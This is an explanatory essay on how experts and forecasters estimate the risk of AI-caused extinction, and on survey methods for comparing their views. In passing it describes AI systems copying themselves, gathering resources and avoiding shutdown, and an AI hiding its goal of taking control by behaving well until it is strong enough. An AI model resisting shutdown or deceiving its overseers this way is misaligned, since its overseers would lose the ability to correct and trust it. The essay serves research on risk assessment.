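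A standard error is of no use to a reader who only wants to know what ten particular people think. Those ten people are the whole population, so their average has no sampling noise, although each figure may still be out of date or badly worded. Sampling noise matters when someone presents that average as the view of "AI experts", because the ten people are then a sample of a larger group.

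## How much disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question?

The superforecasters and experts in the XPT answered the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, so differences in wording can't explain the gap between their answers. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, worked through 172 questions. The organisers gave everyone the same background material, including any earlier estimates by experts.

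Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this slow feedback makes ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. The XPT therefore also used reciprocal scoring, which gave participants good reason to listen to each other by rewarding them for predicting what others would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a further incentive to argue well, which rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

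Four months of discussion nevertheless changed very few minds. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people sought support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, so they may not have realised how sceptical the others were. A more charitable explanation is that participants mostly exchanged arguments rather than new facts, and people with different starting points don't have to agree after hearing arguments they find weak.

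### The spread within each group

Participants disagreed far more within groups than the medians suggest. The medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts differ by a factor of only eight. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero, and at least a tenth of them put the risk below one in five million. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in 1,000 and near certainty, with two far below the rest. The 15 general existential risk experts agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of between ten and 100.

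The factor of 100 billion overstates the practical disagreement, because someone who says one in a trillion and someone who says one in a million would probably support the same policies. The spread among the AI experts matters more, because their answers to the same question ranged from one in 1,000 to 90%, and those risks call for very different responses.

The two groups disagree less about the distant future than the near future if the gap is measured as a ratio, but more if it is measured in percentage points. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grew from 0.02 to 1.1 and then 2.6.

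### Eighty hours of argument

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered these arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a study from April and May 2023 that tested this. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned experts whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed,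 the size of the gap is not evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The study can only show what happens when such people talk at length.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, participants had a call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

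Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
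| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate contributed little even to the small convergence in the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

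Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments afterwards. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out its important argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

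People in other fields also hold on to their beliefs in this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. When asked whether either side's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### What explained the gap?

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups would have scored the same on many capability scales.

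The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people for a long time, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

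Rosenberg and colleagues found three other disagreements that helped explain the gap: how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The difficulty of killing everyone accounts for part of the gap but not most of it, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

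The gap nearly closed when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
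| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics seem to have been less optimistic about AI than their p(doom) implied. They expected trouble to come later and to leave survivors. But nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the sceptics' 20% for the period after 2200 may express little more than uncertainty.

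The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR or a similar AI evaluator that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning whether an evaluator had made this finding would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

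One reason the effect is so small is arithmetic. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, given the event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, given no event).

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic said METR's finding would raise their estimate to 1%, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

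The two groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

This disagreement reflected different views of which outcome needs explaining. Many sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps, while many in the concerned group saw survival that way. Suppose the chain has five steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five steps, but about 97% if survival does. Two people can therefore make similar guesses about each step and reach opposite conclusions because they treat different outcomes as the default.

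Readers of the study disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance shows. One thought the concerned group had to rely on longer arguments because it was predicting a break with the past and the sceptics weren't. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters chosen for their good records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. I give that last point less weight because their records mostly don't cover questions like this one.

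The conditional estimates were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group put the median risk at 37% if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When asked to spend about an hour on nearly the same question, they put it at 17%. Such deaths would have raised their estimate of the risk in the first case but lowered it in the second. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

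### Do people worry less because they know less?

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety research may explain some experts' lack of concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms.

The answers formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

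These clusters of beliefs don't show that experts fall neatly into two camps. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least about 20% must have agreed with both.

Familiarity with the terms was weakly correlated with concern. One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

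The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is roughly four people.

Familiarity with the concepts may correlate with worry because learning them makes people worried, because worried people seek them out, or both. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through a fellowship for people entering the profession. They know the terms because of their work, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. This group could account for much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

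Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that knowledge causes concern. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and people learn little about a field from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read.

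The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject are a better test, and their median estimate barely moved. This is good evidence that people can know the arguments well and still reject them, but weaker evidence about the typical machine-learning researcher, because the organisers chose people who had remained sceptical throughout the XPT. At the Harvard talk, most newcomers raised their estimates. Exposure to the arguments may therefore worry some newcomers without changing settled sceptics' views. Separating the two explanations would require following researchers for several years to see whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

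People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

If months of debate can't settle whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, perhaps nobody should base policy on either number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reissued in 2026 because talk of p(doom) had become so influential. They object that these probabilities look like the output of a tested method when no such method exists. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

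They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a doubter. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. This works less well the more unusual the event is, and extinction from AI is about as unusual as an event can be. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't tell from any of these how likely anyone is to build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

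Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, with the help of past observations, because asteroids are purely physical systems. There is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop, so forecasters have to rely on subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that expressing a judgement as a number does not give it authority.

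They also argue that governments owe people an explanation for restrictions, such as a ban on companies releasing AI models openly. They think a restriction lacks legitimacy if its explanation rests on a probability that reasonable people can reject.

The best reply is that officials can't avoid making a judgement about the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and officials value preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above

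$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

An official who rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk is below 0.1%, even if they never state a number. Rough estimates can also be enough to decide whether to support the rule. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above 0.1%, so both groups would support it. One sceptic in the 2023 study made a similar point, saying that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

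But if the rule cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the two groups would disagree. The "tenth" in the calculation is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these probabilities can't justify an expensive policy to someone who doubts them. They are less convincing if they mean governments should ignore the probabilities altogether, because cheap precautions can make sense across almost the whole range of estimates.

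### How have forecasters done so far?

A subjective probability deserves more trust if the forecaster has a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

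Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in one tournament underestimated progress on such tests but overestimated other signs of progress, such as growth in computing power.

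The XPT's record on AI is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines, but it doesn't show how far to raise their estimates of extinction. In the follow-up survey, where both groups had to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. Much of the gap would therefore remain even if the superforecasters corrected their timelines.

We can't tell whose long-term risk estimates to believe from how accurate their near-term forecasts were. Among the XPT's experts, accuracy had no meaningful relationship to long-term estimates of risk. The experts most and least worried about AI had made very similar near-term predictions, so the results couldn't favour either group. Among the public, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of existential risk, but this may only be because people who are careful with numbers avoid giving high percentages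 to rare events.

### From near events to extinction

Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has tested forecasters over 75 years. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite research in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some questions but were much less accurate than their two-year forecasts.

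Low probabilities are hard to check even over short periods. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 3% chance, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none of the events happens, the second forecaster looks better, because that result had a 68% chance under their forecasts and only a 5% chance under the first forecaster's. It takes about 100 events to get evidence that clear, and human extinction can happen only once.

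Forecasts of smaller disasters partly avoid this problem. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of harm from AI on several scales, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of that last disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasters may be as good as skilled humans on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. But nobody can yet check whether that skill extends to disasters that have never happened.

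LEAP's round from May and June 2026 also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so superforecasters don't always give the lower number. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance by that year of about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. People can start judging these forecasts within a decade.

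How much we can learn about extinction from the results depends on how extinction would happen. If the worst disasters are larger versions of ordinary accidents, everyone should raise their estimate after frequent small accidents and lower it after a quiet decade. But if an AI system had the goal of taking control, a quiet decade would be much less reassuring, because the system might have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

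## How can two people's views be compared more fairly?

The simplest remedy is to ask both people the same question, with a defined outcome and a deadline, such as "What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before the end of 2050?" If one person answers 10% and the other 1%, they really do disagree. Asking about 2100 as well would help show whether they disagree about how dangerous AI is or only about when the danger will come. Every definition leaves something out, and this one doesn't cover an AI takeover that kills nobody, which needs a separate question.

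Two people can reach the same p(doom) from opposite beliefs. Asking them separately how likely AI is to reach a given capability, and how risky it would be if it did, can reveal the difference. The question about risk should also specify when AI reaches that capability, because someone may think superhuman AI would be far more dangerous in 2028 than in 2080, after decades of safety research. If the question only says "superhuman AI", one person may answer with 2028 in mind and another with 2080.

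### Ranges and blanks

A single number doesn't show how unsure someone is. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario AI 2027, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. A list with only one date for him would leave out this 168-year range.

Ranges are harder to interpret when the number is itself a probability. When someone suggested a range of 10% to 90% in 2023, Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, said he would probably give it too. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* labelled this "About even". But Leike may have meant that he had no idea, or that the risk depends on what people do about it.

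A clearer question is where people think their estimate might be in a year. Of two people who say 30%, one may have a settled view and expect to stay between 25% and 35%, while the other is still waiting for evidence and could imagine ending up at 5% or 80%.

Raters also need the option of answering "no basis for a score". The same editors scored remarks that contain nothing like a probability. They gave Geoffrey Hinton "Little chance" on extinction for saying that AI is "definitely a threat to humanity's existence", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "Unlikely" for saying that people need to be careful with very powerful technologies.

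Leaving blanks for such people skews the remaining list towards those who volunteer numbers, so compilers should publish the number of blanks. They should also distinguish people who have said nothing relevant from people who have said that nobody can know.

### Do the raters agree?

If several raters score the same quotations separately, their disagreements show how much a label depends on who assigns it. But the percentage of matching labels can be misleading when most people get the same label.

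Suppose two raters sort 20 public figures into "low" and "high" estimates of risk. Both call 14 people "low" and two people "high". They disagree about the other four, and each rater calls two of those "high". They agree on 16 of 20 people, or 80%. But each used "low" for 80% of people, so two raters handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

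kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here, 80% agreement gives a kappa closer to 0 than to 1.

Raters can all agree on a label and still be wrong, because they may all have read the same misleading quotation. Language models can also share a mistake if their developers trained them on similar text. Political scientists therefore check ratings against outside sources. Bakker (2012) compared experts' placements of European parties with data from party manifestos and an election survey.

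Paul Christiano's September 2026 statement would allow a similar check on AI scores. Raters could read his phrase "meaningful risk" without the footnote, then guess the probability he gave for the next three years, which was 15%.

### Reference vignettes

Some people won't give a probability but will use a scale from 1 to 10, on which two people with the same view may choose different numbers. Reference vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, reveal such differences. Everyone rates the same few imaginary people on the scale they use for themselves, and researchers then compare each person's own rating with the ratings that person gave the imaginary people.

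King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare answers across countries. They called the descriptions "anchoring vignettes", a name unrelated to the pull of an earlier number. One of their examples of the problem comes from the economist Amartya Sen. People in the Indian state of Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are shorter, report some of the least.

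In their main test, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

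The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than the Mexicans did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. Comparing people's self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

The same method could work for AI risk. Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about AI, from 1 to 10, and then asks them to rate three imaginary people:

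- Nora expects AI to cause accidents and fraud, but sees no realistic way for it to kill most people.
- Omar thinks humans will probably keep control of AI this century, but sees a serious chance that they lose it and most people die.
- Petra thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone this century.

Hugo and Iris both give their own view a 6, but they use the scale differently.

| View | Hugo's rating | Iris's rating |
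|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 4 |
| Omar | 5 | 7 |
| Petra | 8 | 10 |
| Their own | 6 | 6 |

Hugo is more worried than Omar, and Omar is more worried than Iris, so Hugo is more worried than Iris. That would still be true if Hugo had given himself a 5, because he would then be as worried as Omar.

King and colleagues' simplest correction uses only this order. J vignettes give 2J + 1 possible positions, so three vignettes give seven: below Nora, level with her, between her and Omar, and so on, up to above Petra. Hugo is in position 5 and Iris is in position 3.

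If each person stretches or shifts the scale evenly, researchers can also calculate a distance:

position = (own rating − Nora's rating) / (Petra's rating − Nora's rating).

This gives Hugo (6 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.67 and Iris (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.33. Omar scores 0.5 for both, which fits the assumption of even stretching. These numbers are positions between two imaginary views, not probabilities of catastrophe.

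King and colleagues recommend asking people for their own rating first, then showing the vignettes in random order. They usually used five to seven vignettes but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. Asking people to pick the vignette closest to themselves worked less well, partly because respondents struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind.

### When vignettes fail

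The method assumes consistent scale use, meaning that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the imaginary people. An AI executive would break this assumption if they rated Omar 7 but rated their own identical view 4 because a 7 might look bad.

It also assumes that everyone understands each vignette the same way. This assumption would fail if one reader took "lose control" to mean that an AI seizes power and another to mean that companies automate too many decisions.

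An eye test gave the method some early support. King and colleagues compared data on eyesight from China and Slovakia. A standard eye chart showed clearly worse sight in China, but a standard analysis of people's self-ratings found almost no difference. After correction with vignettes, the self-ratings also showed worse sight in China.

Later tests were less favorable. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, examined health vignettes from surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries. Depending on the topic, only 44% to 70% of respondents ranked the five vignettes in the expected order. A stricter test rejected the assumption of shared understanding for every topic, and the largest differences were between countries. The assumption of consistent scale use held up better, but the team could test it only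 for eyesight and mobility.

In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) tested both assumptions, consistent scale use and shared understanding of the vignettes, among older people in England. They rejected both, though a weaker test did not reject consistent scale use for mental abilities. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covers eight African and Asian countries, reports that both assumptions failed between countries but that shared understanding held within some of them. Vignettes are therefore safer for comparing people from similar backgrounds. For AI, that might mean comparing two machine-learning researchers rather than a researcher and a politician.

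Adding detail to a vignette doesn't always help. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues point out that an annual visit to the doctor may suggest good health to people in a rich country but illness to people in a poor one. An AI vignette that mentioned a model "escaping" could cause a similar problem, since a security engineer and a novelist would imagine different things.

Vignettes can also correct for differences in how experts use a rating scale. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 666 experts' ratings of 434 parties in 48 countries, on a scale from 0 for extreme left to 10 for extreme right. The experts also placed three imaginary parties on the same scale. North American experts put the imaginary centre party noticeably further left than experts elsewhere did. But the corrected and uncorrected scores had a correlation of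 0.992, so the correction mattered mainly for individual parties and for comparisons between regions.

Ratings of AI opinion might not work as well as ratings of economic left and right, a familiar idea with fairly settled content. *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions* (2022) describes more difficulty with the socio-cultural scale, because its core issues differ between countries. "Pessimism about AI" has the same problem, since it may refer to extinction, lost jobs or disappointing products.

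Vignettes given to raters also don't show how the public figure uses words. If several raters give Omar the same score, they probably share a standard, but they still don't know what Christiano means by "high risk" unless he rates Omar himself.

### Rob Bensinger's AI views snapshots

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who had run the 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, complained that debates on Twitter were mostly about which tribe people belonged to. He published a one-page form, the AI views snapshot, on which people mark the probability they assign to each of about a dozen statements. They can also mark which probabilities they think a reasonable, informed person could hold.

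Several statements are about "STEM+ AI", which is AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People estimate whether it will exist by 2035 and by 2100, whether AIs would be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its creation, and whether they would do so. Other statements are about how well researchers and governments will deal with the danger. Field borrowed the definition of STEM+ AI for a survey of experts because it gave the experts a concrete benchmark without ruling out other abilities.

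The form gives more detail than a p(doom). For example, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, expected STEM+ AI by 2035 and thought that AIs would be able to disempower humanity within ten years, but didn't expect them to do it. A low p(doom) alone would have grouped Tang with people who think such AI is impossible. From Tang's answers, another participant quickly saw that they disagreed mainly about whether researchers would solve enough of the safety problem and whether governments would act sensibly.

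Tang's snapshot also exposed a flaw in the definition of STEM+ AI. Tang gave a 99% chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but only a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. Tang explained this apparent contradiction by saying that human scientists would improve greatly with AI's help. The definition compares AI with the best humans, whose abilities can rise, so AI could meet the standard in 2035 and fall short in 2100.

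Other statements were ambiguous too. One was that AI will disempower humanity within three months of first reaching STEM+ abilities. Someone could give a low answer because they expect AI to improve slowly or because they expect it to be safe. One user asked whether a friendly AI that took over and created a good world would count as disempowering humanity. Another decided that humans remain in power as long as most governments still collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals.

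More statements therefore create more chances for misunderstanding, and the results are hard to combine into a ranking. Suppose someone gives a 50% to 90% chance that STEM+ AI will exist by 2100, and a 10% to 50% chance that, if it does, it will disempower humanity within ten years. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives a 5% to 45% chance of both. The snapshot is much better than a single number for finding out why two people disagree, but worse for comparing hundreds of people quickly.

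Bensinger put his own answers behind a link and warned that seeing them first might anchor people. Survey designers could easily copy this precaution.

### Grouping people by their reasoning

Simon Fraser University publishes a chart by William Leiss and Richard Smith that keeps the single number but adds the reasoning behind it. They put people into four groups:

- "Tractable", for those who think external control of AI is sufficient.
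- "Serious", for those who think the problem is solvable with effort.
- "Severe", for those who think external control is inadequate.
- "Near-certain", for those who think alignment is unsolvable.

If two people both say 20%, the chart can show that one trusts existing kinds of control and the other doesn't. If someone gave a range, the chart shows that too.

The groups also have problems. "Near-certain" describes a probability rather than a line of reasoning, so a high number might influence which group someone is put in. External control also differs from alignment, since a person could think that nobody can make an AI share human values but that outside restrictions could still contain it. People who doubt that AI will become powerful enough to need much control don't clearly fit any group. As with a p(doom) taken from a vague remark, a rater assigns each person's group, and another rater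 might choose a different one.

The chart flags people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI. Leiss and Smith say the flag describes professional constraints and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Readers can use it without knowing whether someone's position raises or lowers their estimate. However, the flag doesn't cover people whose careers depend on the risk being high.

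Field asked people to rate statements and then looked for answers that went together, which avoided guessing at their reasoning. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI gave it 1.8. This links what people want to a specific belief about control, which a p(doom) can't do. But it requires people to fill in a questionnaire, and most of the famous people on public lists haven't.

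### LeCun and Christiano compared

*What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* uses 12 labels across its questions, from "Very unlikely" to "Almost certain". Numbering them from 1 to 12 gives Yann LeCun and Christiano each a two-number score.

| | Will AI automate most human labour? | Will AI cause human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 | 1 |
| Christiano | 8 | 2 |

The quotations suggest that the two men disagree more about the danger of AI than about what it will be able to do, but these scores put them far apart on capability and close together on danger.

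LeCun's automation score of 1 comes from his remark about jobs, although he has also predicted superhuman AI. Christiano's 8 comes from a remark that he is fairly optimistic about automating something if it works but takes a huge amount of labour. That remark is weak evidence of his views on most human jobs, so a careful rater would leave the score blank or look for better evidence.

The scale puts Christiano and LeCun only one step apart on extinction, although their statements are very different. Christiano put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at 10% to 20%, while LeCun considered most other causes of extinction more likely than AI. LeCun was also describing the risk without strong regulation, a condition missing from his label.

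The next table applies the remedies, with a date for each statement.

| Question | LeCun | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Will superhuman or similarly powerful AI arrive? | Yes, no date given (November 2024) | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (2023) |
| Will humans irreversibly lose control by September 2029? | No number | 15% (September 2026) |
| How likely is catastrophe if superhuman AI exists? | Expects it to stay under human control, no number (November 2024) | No number for this condition, but "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers go as fast as they can (November 2026) |
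| How likely is human extinction? | Less than from most other causes, no number (October 2023) | No separate number, but 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover (2023) |
| How might their estimate change within a year? | Unknown | Unknown |
| How would they rate Nora, Omar and Petra? | Unknown | Unknown |

Both men think very powerful AI is possible, but LeCun's date is missing, so they could still disagree by decades about when it might arrive. Their clearest disagreement is about control. In October 2023 LeCun argued that "objective-driven" AI would be safe because people would set its goals and limits. This is partly a claim about a particular design, so it doesn't show how safe he thinks AI would be if companies built something else.

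The dates also matter, because LeCun's statements are two to three years older than Christiano's latest ones and AI has advanced enormously since then. To compare them within one year, a rater could use LeCun's October 2023 remark and Christiano's April 2023 estimate of 10% to 20%. Christiano was clearly more worried. Several raters working separately would probably put LeCun near Nora and Christiano near Omar or a little above, but it would take a trial to find out how closely the raters agree.

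The size of the gap is unknown because LeCun compared AI with other causes of extinction without saying how likely he thought those were. If he thinks most of them have about a 1% chance, his estimate for AI is well below 1%. If he thinks they have a one-in-a-million chance, his estimate for AI is thousands of times lower.
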